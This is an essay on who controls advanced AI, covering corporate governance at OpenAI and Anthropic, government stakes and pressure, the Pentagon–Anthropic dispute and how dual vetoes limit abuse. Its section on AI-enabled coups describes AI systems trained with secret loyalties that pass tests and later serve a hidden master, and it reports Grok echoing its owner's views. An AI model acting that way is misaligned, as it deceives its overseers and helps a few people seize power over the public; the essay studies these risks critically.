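OpenAI began as a nonprofit and restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' financial interests. The attorneys general of Delaware and California set conditions before agreeing to the change. According to Delaware News (2025), the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can also remove them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release.

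Under OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI's foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of stock. The critics' coalition Not For Private Gain points out that the foundation's right to remove directors is not exclusive, so someone else might remove a director the foundation wanted to keep.

The two boards also overlap. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists the chief executive, Sam Altman, among the foundation's directors, and the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez and Robin Vince were joining both boards. A director who approves a risky launch for the company may later have to judge it for the foundation. Adding directors who sit only on the foundation's board would reduce this conflict. Since its restructuring, the foundation has added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to its own board.

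A board may find it hard to dismiss a chief executive even when it has a clear right to do so. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, but most of the staff threatened to leave and he returned within a week.

OpenAI must also report on how it is keeping its promises. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) expected the first report soon and listed what it should contain so that the public and the attorneys general could check it.

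### Anthropic's founders and trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Delaware law lets shareholders sue if the directors fail to balance the company's different duties, but gives no such right to other people the company affects.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, describes two bodies with power over the board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees should have no financial interest in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors. A separate company owned by the seven founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic planned to create that share just before the listing, which would secure the founders' control as thousands of new owners bought in.

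Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four can direct it. Each founder's ordinary shares carry another 1.6% of the votes. Together with the special share, this gives the founders about 61% of the votes, though they own only about 10% of the company, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

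NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. The trust would have to act through the directors. If it elected five members of a nine-person board, for example, those five could outvote the others and dismiss him, and the trust could replace any of the five who refused.

It is doubtful that the trust could win a dispute with the founders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, notes that a large enough majority of stockholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and quotes a defence of this rule as "a kind of failsafe" against the trustees. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust protects the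 mission mainly when the founders and employees disagree among themselves.

The founders also have a say in choosing directors. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on the committee that nominates them. The stock exchange normally requires independent directors on such committees, but exempts companies under one party's control. Once most founders have left, their special share will disappear and the board will divide into three groups with three-year terms, so each yearly election will cover only about a third of the seats.

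Tunnelling is more tempting when people hold a larger share of the votes than of the equity. If Musk diverted $100 million from SpaceX to another of his firms, he would lose $42 million as a shareholder, using the letter's figure. If Anthropic's founders diverted the same amount from Anthropic, they would together lose only about $10 million. On this measure alone they have the stronger incentive, but they face more obstacles. Four founders would have to agree, the trust chooses most of the board, and only independent directors sit on the audit committee. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge suggests that money is not their main motive, but it does not limit their power.

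### Leaders' other interests

When SpaceX took over xAI, Musk controlled both companies, much as the Union Pacific's insiders controlled both the railway and its builder. Overpaying for xAI would have hurt SpaceX's other shareholders, and underpaying would have hurt xAI's. The deal created an opportunity for tunnelling, but that does not show that any took place.

OpenAI handled a smaller conflict more openly. In 2024 it made a deal to use content from Reddit, in which Altman held shares. OpenAI disclosed his stake, and said its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it.

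At Anthropic, some directors' investments could affect decisions on safety. KSL reports that Chris Liddell, a former White House official, sits on the board's safety and risk committee. Financial Express reports a proposed $3 million share purchase involving Liddell, and interest in buying up to $300 million in shares from a charitable fund set up by Reed Hastings, the lead independent director. A director with a large holding would lose money by voting to hold back a profitable model, though investors usually like directors to own shares because it gives them a reason to protect the company's value.

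### Changes to Grok's answers

The best-documented cases in which a chatbot's answers appeared to suit its owner involve Grok. In May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Musk had often posted about the subject. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and against company policy, and promised to publish the instructions from then on.

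In July 2025, users noticed that a new version of Grok looked up Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions. xAI said the model had tried to match the company's views, and changed the model's instructions again.

xAI's own statements confirm that someone altered Grok's instructions in May and that the model consulted Musk's opinions in July. They do not show that Musk ordered either, and the second may have been an accident of training. For anyone worried about misuse, though, it is troubling enough that one person could change what a widely used system told the public, and that users rather than any inspector noticed.

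### Promises to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. In September Amodei called on all leading developers to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's AI division supported him, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed.

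Mowshowitz takes the share filing to mean that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI.

Other companies have kept similar flexibility. OpenAI's safety framework of April 2025 allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2025 Google withdrew a pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms, and argued that democracies should lead in AI.

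This is corruption only if somebody abused their position for private gain. There is also a respectable argument for withdrawing a promise to stop, since a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But a company that only wanted the revenue could make the same argument, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. Whatever the motive, a promise that a company can withdraw once it becomes expensive gives the public little protection.

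### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, spent about 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's description of its access. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and internal staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

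METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

Readers cannot check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It did so to keep out information that "could accelerate other AI developers". According to the report, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material.

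Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show others how to go faster.

Both reasons could well be true. But the same passage might be dangerous to publish, useful to a competitor and embarrassing to the company, and only the company and METR know which of these apply. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report. A regulator with a legal right to read it could also judge the redactions without showing the contents to competitors.

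The arrangement did not stop METR from criticising its host. Two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, METR reported that the company's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Days later Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, a judgement it based on expectations of future models rather than observations of current ones.

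METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of weaknesses in a staff survey.

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free access to their models. Its staff are therefore more independent than the Boeing employees who checked aircraft for the FAA. But the companies grant this access voluntarily, and a company that dislikes a report can refuse METR access in the future.

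It would be unfair to hold METR's criticisms against Anthropic while treating the lack of similar reports on its rivals as evidence of a clean record. Anthropic's problems are better known partly because it let METR assess it. METR was assessing the speed of research, not looking for executives who misuse models, so its report is not evidence either way about such misuse.

### Whistleblowers and listed companies' duties

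Employees see more of an AI company than any visitor does. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, forbids AI developers to punish certain safety staff who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities. A danger counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. US securities law separately protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Neither law may protect an engineer who reports an executive for using an unreleased model to spy on a politician.

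Staff can also resign, as some did at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. A resignation may alert the public, but it ends the person's access to the systems, and the company can replace them with someone less worried.

A company listed on a stock market must publish audited accounts, describe its main risks and disclose significant dealings with its leaders. Much of what the public knows about control of Anthropic comes from its share filing. OpenAI does not have these duties yet, though The Paypers reports that it may list as early as 2027.

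These rules exist to protect investors, so they cover harm to other people mainly where it could reduce the value of the shares. A filing can comply with them and still give a safety regulator very little information. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's filing mentions the risk to humanity's survival only briefly and plays down the danger.

### Whether rivals, investors, staff and courts restrain the companies

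Supporters of private control can point to pressures that a government monopoly would not face. Customers who distrust one company's model can buy another's, and a regulator can shut down one developer without leaving the country with none. But when companies race, competition also discourages caution. A developer that delays a model for three months of extra tests may lose customers to the others, though it would lose little if they all delayed. This is why Amodei wants a joint slowdown, and why a company's promise to slow down alone is hard to keep.

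Some of the companies also have a financial stake in their competitors. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to sell $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Anthropic's business partners mostly hold shares without votes, so the sale would not necessarily give them control. But Google competes with Anthropic and also profits when Anthropic does well, so it has somewhat less reason to expose Anthropic's faults.

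Investors did not seem to mind that new shareholders could not outvote Anthropic's founders. The company raised more than $107 billion from the public and private sales together, at a price above its target range. Unhappy shareholders can still sell, which would hurt the founders because each kept more than 98% of his or her holding after selling about $280 million of shares in the offering. Those holdings give the founders a strong reason to avoid waste and scandal, but no reason to avoid harming outsiders if the harm is profitable and stays hidden.

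Staff have more power than shareholders at a company that depends on a few hundred researchers, but OpenAI's staff used theirs in 2023 to bring Altman back. Many employees also own shares. The Paypers expected Anthropic's listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former staff. People in that position may hesitate to report something that would lower the share price.

Courts can impose large costs, but they are slow. The Straits Times reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety. For years the company had resisted shareholders who tried to raise such issues at its annual meetings, and Zuckerberg, who held about 60% of the votes, could defeat any proposal he disliked. A settlement does not prove every allegation, but it suggests that litigation achieved something shareholder votes could not.

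Some companies may try to keep such disputes out of court. Before SpaceX's filing became public, the NYC Comptroller and other pension fund officials objected to reported plans to force shareholders' claims into arbitration and to limit lawsuits on the company's behalf. Arbitration is usually private. If McComb had taken his claim against Crédit Mobilier to a private hearing, Oakes Ames's letters might have stayed secret.

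### Abuses that leave the accounts untouched

Most of these checks track money. If an executive has the company buy overpriced chips from a firm he owns, an auditor has a fair chance of noticing, and shareholders could sue to recover the loss. But if he has a chatbot favour one party before an election, or uses an unreleased model to search for compromising material on a regulator, no money leaves the company and the accounts remain accurate. The share price may even rise if the regulator backs down.

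OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's trust have wider duties than an auditor and could treat such conduct as a betrayal of the mission, but they would first have to learn of it. Anthropic's trustees would then have to act through the board, while the executive might already be using the model against anyone who tried to stop him.

To catch an owner who misuses the company's AI early on, an independent reviewer would need to see who uses its most powerful models, what they use them for, and who can change the models' instructions. Publishing a chatbot's instructions, as xAI promised to do, covers a small part of this. It would expose a crude order to praise the owner, but not a preference that engineers had trained into the model, or anything about models the company uses only internally.

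## Assessing a government-run or government-controlled project

In November 2026 the board of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, rejected an offer by its former chief executive, Jensen Huang, to return to his job, then reinstated him days later, on 23 November. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," President Trump said, according to Action News Jax's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. The US government owned no shares in Nvidia. A government can evidently influence who runs an AI company without owning any of it, so a comparison of public and private control has to consider more than share ownership.

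### Steps towards government control

Of the forms of control over AI, a national project has advanced least in the United States. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended one modelled on the Manhattan Project. A year later, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to build an AI platform for scientific research, called the Genesis Mission. The department works on it with private AI companies rather than replacing them.

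Minority stakes are much more widespread. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a count from the Cato Institute, a think tank. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals, including 14 in the chip sector and some for rights to buy shares later. In the largest, in August 2025, the government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. Days earlier, Trump had called for Intel's chief executive to resign. The stake has since been worth as much as $61 billion and recently about $41 billion, a large gain for taxpayers so far.

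The government has no such stake in OpenAI or Anthropic, but proposals have come from both the left and the right. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a public fund to hold 50% of the big AI companies and give the public a say in how the technology develops. *Automatic for the people?* (Dolan) describes reports that senior officials had already held preliminary talks with companies about giving up shares voluntarily. *Sanders follows Trump toward government stakes in private firms* (Chalfant, 2026) found members of both parties unenthusiastic about Sanders's bill. In July, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government a 5% stake, while a source said Anthropic had held no such talks. According to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, Trump has since told TIME that he "might" take stakes in both.

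A government that owns part of a company has a reason to regulate it leniently. If a new export rule lowered Intel's value by 10%, the government would lose about $4 billion on paper. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) proposes that a separate public fund hold any AI shares, with little or no voting power and no link to the ministries that regulate or buy AI. This would help with conflicts of interest that come from ownership, but it would not have stopped the president from pressing Nvidia's board, which he did without the government holding any shares in the company.

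How the government acquired its stakes is also a concern. Congress authorised the purchase of bank shares in the 2008 financial crisis, but Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that it did not approve the current programme. Some Democrats have asked for documents on several of the deals and worry that nothing prevents the stakes from influencing permit decisions.

### Officials who own shares in the industry

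Trump owned Nvidia shares when he intervened. CBS News' *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant* reports, based on his ethics filings, that he held between $13 million and $58 million of them at the end of 2025. The share price rose by more than 30% on the day Huang returned. CBS News estimates that this added between $1.3 million and $14.8 million to the value of Trump's shares.

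Huang had resigned after reports of an affair with a woman suspected of spying for China. Nvidia said its board had relied on "input from senior levels of the United States government" in concluding that he posed no security risk. The company did not say which officials gave the assurances or on what basis (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Federal authorities were still investigating.

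The White House replied that independent institutions manage the president's portfolio, that it copies market indexes, and that neither he nor his family can influence it. This answers a charge of insider trading better than one of conflict of interest, because Trump signs the disclosures and so can know that he owns Nvidia shares even if he never chose to buy them.

Still, the filings do not show that Trump acted for the money. Even the highest estimate of his holding is less than 1% of his fortune, which Forbes puts at over $6 billion, and he gave other reasons, including Nvidia's importance to the American lead over China. Hindustan Times' *Trump bought Nvidia shares worth up to $265,000* reports that his administration had also announced limits on chip shipments to Southeast Asia a week before Huang's return. Those limits were unlikely to help Nvidia. On this evidence, Trump had a serious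 conflict of interest, but nobody has established corruption.

Federal conflict-of-interest law forbids government employees to take part in decisions that enrich them, but Richard Painter, a former White House ethics lawyer, told CBS News that it exempts the president, the vice president and members of Congress. Several of Trump's appointees sold their Nvidia shares after taking office, including an ambassador who had reported owning between $5 million and $25 million worth. A company can ask a conflicted chief executive to step aside, as OpenAI says it did when it made a deal with Reddit, but nobody in the executive branch can require a president to do so.

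A more serious allegation concerns chip exports to the United Arab Emirates. In September 2025 the New York Times reported on two deals. In one, an Emirati state-backed firm agreed to make a $2 billion investment using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the families of Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. Shortly afterwards, the administration agreed to let the Emirates import hundreds of thousands of advanced AI chips. The newspaper said it had no evidence that either deal was offered in return for the other, and the White House denied wrongdoing. Proving an exchange would take evidence such as messages linking the two negotiations. But even if there was no bargain, an official whose family does business with a foreign buyer should not decide what that buyer gets.

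### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The best-documented case of a government using its power against an AI developer began in February 2026. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and in March the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This let the Pentagon bar its contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work.

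Anthropic sued in two courts and has won in one. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Pentagon from labeling Anthropic AI a "supply chain risk"*. In August she ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising the government, and had shown no real basis for believing it would sabotage its own model. The Pentagon had still been pursuing a contract with the company immediately after blacklisting it.

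On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse military tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The dissenting judge thought the law was not written for contractors that enforce their restrictions openly.

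Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The majority found it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request in November, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it.

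The Pentagon had a legitimate worry that an AI supplier with its own views on warfare might withhold its system in an emergency, as the private owner of nuclear weapons might in Hart and colleagues' example. But it could have dealt with that by buying from another supplier. It went further and barred its contractors from using Claude in defence work. If Lin is right about the motive, officials used national security powers to punish a critic.

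In the dispute, private ownership also allowed Anthropic to refuse in public, keep its other customers and take the government to court. The manager of a national AI project who had the same objection to a surveillance programme could resign, but the minister could then appoint someone who did not object.

### China's companies and its chip fund

The Chinese government has a great deal of control over AI companies it does not own. Private firms such as DeepSeek and Alibaba build many of China's best models. Since August 2023, Chinese rules have required AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values". State-linked investors also hold small stakes with special rights, known as golden shares. In 2021, one such investor took a 1% stake in the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and with it one of the three seats on the subsidiary's board.

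When Grok consulted its owner's opinions, xAI treated this as a fault and changed the model's instructions. In China, by contrast, the rules require chatbots to avoid criticizing the ruling party. This may not be corruption under the definition used here, because the party acts openly and through law. But if private gain includes power for one's own group, a party that uses AI to protect itself from criticism gains a great deal.

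The conduct alleged at China's state chip fund is closer to ordinary corruption. The government set up the fund in 2014 to invest in domestic chipmakers. In July 2022 the party's anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, who ran the fund, and it also investigated executives at the firm that managed the money. The announcement of an investigation does not prove wrongdoing.

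A related case did end in a conviction. Zhao Weiguo had chaired Tsinghua Unigroup, a technology group whose chip businesses the fund had backed. Investigators accused him of steering the group's business to companies run by his relatives and friends, a form of tunnelling, and in 2025 a court gave him a suspended death sentence. A state university had owned 51% of the group and Zhao's company the other 49%. Majority state ownership did not protect the group's assets from its chairman, and any partnership between a government and an AI company's founders could face the same risk.

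China punishes officials and executives who steal from the state, sometimes very harshly. Outsiders cannot properly test the evidence in these cases, because the courts answer to the same party as the investigators. The investigators also work for the party's leaders, so they offer no protection if those leaders misuse AI.

### How secrecy would weaken the checks

American officials face more independent checks, and some are working. Voters gave the Democrats control of Congress in November 2026, and CBS News reports that the new Congress is expected to investigate the government's stakes in companies. The courts have ruled against the government in one of Anthropic's two cases, but the Pentagon could still enforce the designation at issue in the other case more than eight months after making it.

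Inspectors general, who audit government departments from the inside, are now a weaker check on those departments. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals broke the law, which requires advance notice to Congress, but she did not reinstate the inspectors. An executive order from January 2025 also aimed to make civil servants in policy jobs easier to dismiss. We can't measure how many inquiries or objections these actions have prevented, but people who can lose their jobs for displeasing the president have more reason to keep quiet.

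Classifying an AI project would weaken nearly all the checks at once:

| Check | What it can normally do | What classification would change |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Remove the leaders responsible | Voters would not know what the project had done |
| Legislature | Refuse money and question officials | Perhaps only a few members would see the details, with little expert help |
| Courts | Stop unlawful acts | Victims might not know they had a case, and the government could withhold evidence as a state secret |
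| Inspectors general | Audit the project from inside | The defence secretary can block some inquiries on security grounds, though he must tell Congress |
| Information requests | Give journalists and researchers official records | Properly classified records are exempt |
| Staff who report abuse | Alert the press or an outside authority | Telling the press could be a crime, so staff would have to rely on approved channels |

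Government secrecy could also protect a private project. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an essay on LessWrong, predicts that an AI company's leaders would want to tell the president about a secret breakthrough even if their intentions were bad. If they hid it from him and an employee exposed them, he might shut the project down. If they had already told him that the technology was dangerous and must be kept from China, he would probably see the employee as a traitor. The essay expects that only a few dozen people would check whether the system is safe, and that a similarly small group of company and White House leaders would decide which of their warnings to take seriously.

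The essay proposes publishing what the newest systems can do, along with the developer's reasons for thinking them safe, and giving at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access. The systems' underlying files would stay secret. The author admits that some dangerous people would learn things sooner, but thinks foreign spies would find out most of it anyway, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. That forecast could be wrong, but the author is right to distinguish between protecting a system from theft and hiding its existence from the public.

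### Replacing the people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could help a small group, or even one person, seize power, including in an established democracy. The argument starts from the fact that even dictators need other people to carry the weapons, run the ministries and keep the economy going. When Soviet hardliners attempted a coup in August 1991, for example, an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days.

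The more people a plot needs, the more likely it is that one of them will refuse and expose it. Suppose each person has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is about 90% with ten people, but only about one in 23,000 with 1,000. Real soldiers and officials do not decide independently, since they watch one another, and one refusal rarely stops a coup. Even so, if AI systems could do the work of 990 of those 1,000 people, the plotter would have only ten to persuade.

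Davidson and colleagues identify three ways this could happen. First, an institution's leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. A president might do this openly, by buying military robots that obey his office and have no duty to refuse an illegal order. Second, someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty. It would behave normally in tests and for its official users, then serve someone else when it mattered. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan strategy, design weapons or break into computers, while their opponents had nothing comparable.

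*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three routes to power. Plotters could turn existing armed forces against the state, a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the checks on their power. The last route might never look like a coup, because each step could seem lawful.

One objection to this argument is that developers could train AI systems to refuse orders to break the constitution, and the systems might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts. Davidson and colleagues want developers to do something like this and to let outsiders check for hidden loyalties. But whether a system refuses depends on the people who train it, and they may be the ones planning to misuse it. A coup could also be harder to carry out if rival groups have AI systems of similar quality, and robots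 able to replace an army would take time to build. Nobody has yet carried out a coup of this kind, so the argument relies on predictions about what AI will be able to do and on how much past coups depended on human cooperation.

### Heads of state and company leaders

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, a summary of the same work, names leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt such a coup. A head of state already commands the army and the police, and many people will follow his orders because they assume the orders are lawful. But he may not understand the technology, and he needs engineers to adapt it for him. A company's leader has the engineers and could secretly make systems that the whole government uses loyal to himself. But he has no soldiers, and the state can arrest him or cut off the company's electricity.

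History suggests that heads of state are a greater danger than company leaders. Many elected leaders have dismantled the checks on their own power, while companies have rarely taken over a country. The main exception, the East India Company, conquered much of India with a private army. But the record may be a poor guide, because no company has had a technology that could replace soldiers as well as weapons. If AI gave company leaders the military force they lack, the difference in danger would narrow.

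A national AI project would give one leader control of both the armed forces and the engineers. If developers stay private, a leader has to seek their cooperation, but this helps only if they are prepared to withhold it. Anthropic refused the Pentagon at considerable cost, whereas Nvidia's board reversed itself within days. A company might also cooperate willingly in return for contracts or protection from rivals. Governments can also compel companies. American officials considered acting against Anthropic under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence.

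### The democratic case for public AI

The case for public control starts with legitimacy. If AI systems come to do most intellectual work, the people who direct them will make decisions about jobs, policing and war that affect everybody. Citizens can vote out a government, but neither they nor the other shareholders can vote out Musk or Zuckerberg. The US Constitution also bars the government, but not private companies, from punishing people for their opinions, and Anthropic relied on that rule in court. On this view, a public developer may often perform badly but is at least bound by rules that the public can enforce.

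Public ownership could also change the developer's aims, because a government answers to the people who would be harmed if it skipped a safety test. If one public project replaced several competing companies, it could pause without losing customers to a domestic rival, though it might still lose ground to a foreign one. There would also be fewer projects in which somebody could make a fatal mistake.

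Another argument is about who receives the money. Sam Altman's plan would give the government 5% of six large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Nvidia. Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value these stakes at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the original shares each year and prices rose by 10% a year, it would collect about $1.4 trillion over a decade, but the fund would then be empty. Hill and Menke prefer a permanent fund like Norway's, which spends returns and keeps its capital. Kalash suggests the public could also take its share as computing power for universities and small companies, or as AI tools for schools and hospitals.

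Some of these benefits do not require the state to own the developers. A fund can hold shares without controlling the companies, and regulation can make a company pay for some of the harm it causes. Legitimacy is the hardest benefit to secure without state ownership, but it supports a government project only to the extent that the public can actually influence it. A commenter on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* doubts that any existing process could let humanity as a whole decide what a superhuman AI should aim for, and expects that involving the president would hand the power to him. That may be too pessimistic about countries with strong parliaments and courts, though even there voters could not judge a classified project.

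Some supporters of public AI therefore want an open project rather than a secret national one. In September 2025 two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model they had trained on a public supercomputer. They published the model, its training methods and details of its data, so anyone can inspect it or build on it. A public developer of this kind gives officials expertise independent of companies, and gives citizens an alternative if they distrust commercial models. This openness also makes it hard to hide loyalties in the model, because many people can look for them.

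Apertus is far less capable than the leading commercial models, however, and a government would be reluctant to publish a system that could help people make weapons. Pressure to classify a public model would grow as it became more capable, and classifying it would remove the openness that made it trustworthy. A government could keep the model's files secret and still publish its rules of use, its test results and the names of those who can change its instructions. Officials might stop publishing this information during a crisis, so the law would need to require publication before the model became powerful.

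## Weighing the possible arrangements for controlling advanced AI

A national AI project needs only the government's approval to act, while a company under close government supervision may also need its own leaders' approval. Bostrom thinks this dual veto could make an extreme concentration of power less likely. Simple arithmetic shows how much protection it might give and how easily that protection could disappear.

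### How much a second veto is worth

Suppose the leaders of an AI company and the leaders of the government would each have a 0.2 probability of abusing their control of advanced AI if nobody could stop them. This number is invented, and it is the same for both because the experiments on honesty gave no general reason to trust one sector more than the other.

Let p₁ and p₂ be the two probabilities and ρ the correlation between the two decisions. The probability that both would go along with an abuse is:

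p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

This rearranges a formula from Open Risk Manual's *Default Correlation* about two borrowers who both fail to repay. If the two decide independently, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. If both probabilities are 0.2, the second term is 0.16ρ.

| Who can commit the abuse | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One decider | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Company and government together, deciding independently | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.04 |
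| Company and government together, with a correlation of 0.5 | 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Either of them alone, deciding independently | 1 − 0.8² | 0.36 |
| Any of three companies alone, deciding independently | 1 − 0.8³ | 0.49 |

An independent second veto cuts the risk by four fifths, but capture undoes much of that by making the two sides' willingness to commit an abuse correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, if one side is willing, the chance that the other is willing too rises from 20% to 60%. This could happen if officials hoped for jobs at the company, or if the president could get an uncooperative chief executive dismissed. The research on capture gives no figure for this correlation in AI policy, so the 0.5 is also only an illustration.

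An arrangement that is a dual veto on paper could belong in almost any row of the table, depending on what each side can physically do. There is effectively only one decider if the government can compel the company to obey, or if the company can train and use a model without telling the government. If each side has its own copy of the system and can use it without the other, the risk is 0.36, which is higher than with a single owner.

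The two sides might also make the same mistakes because they use the same AI for advice. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment with 18,000 tasks in which pairs of AI agents worked one after the other. When both agents were copies of one model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks where either failed, a correlation of about 0.92. Putting that correlation into the formula gives a risk of 0.19, so the second veto would add almost no protection. Failures overlapped less when the second agent was a different model. The experiment used a small model and measured broken rules rather than abuses of power, but a regulator who checks a company's safety case with the company's own AI is taking a similar risk.

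### Two officials who could talk to each other

Anti-corruption bodies often recommend that two officials approve each decision. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this on 192 participants in Munich. One player, the client, could send an official a bribe, which the experimenter tripled. An official who accepted it could keep the money and do nothing, or do the client a favour that cost the official a little and harmed the public more than it helped the two of them. The same players met for ten rounds.

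In some groups, two officials had to agree. If they still disagreed after a second vote and a minute of online chat, the client got no favour, so either official could block the deal. Corrupt deals succeeded 25% of the time with one official. If two officials had each decided independently at that rate, we would expect about 6% of deals to succeed. With two officials, 47% succeeded when each received the full bribe and 42% when they split it.

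Schikora concludes that pairs were better at working out that returning the favour would keep the bribes coming. Some of the lone officials who blocked a deal had taken the bribe and cheated the client.

A company and a government are less alike than the two players who shared a bribe in the experiment, and those players did not risk prison. Other evidence on two-person rules is mixed. *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019) tested such a rule on the people offering the bribe and found no effect in a single round, but fewer bribes when the game was repeated. Still, Schikora's result is a reason not to rely on the figure of 0.04. A second veto protects the public best if its holder would be harmed by the abuse and cannot make a private deal with the other side.

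### Blocked benefits, limited harm and late vetoes

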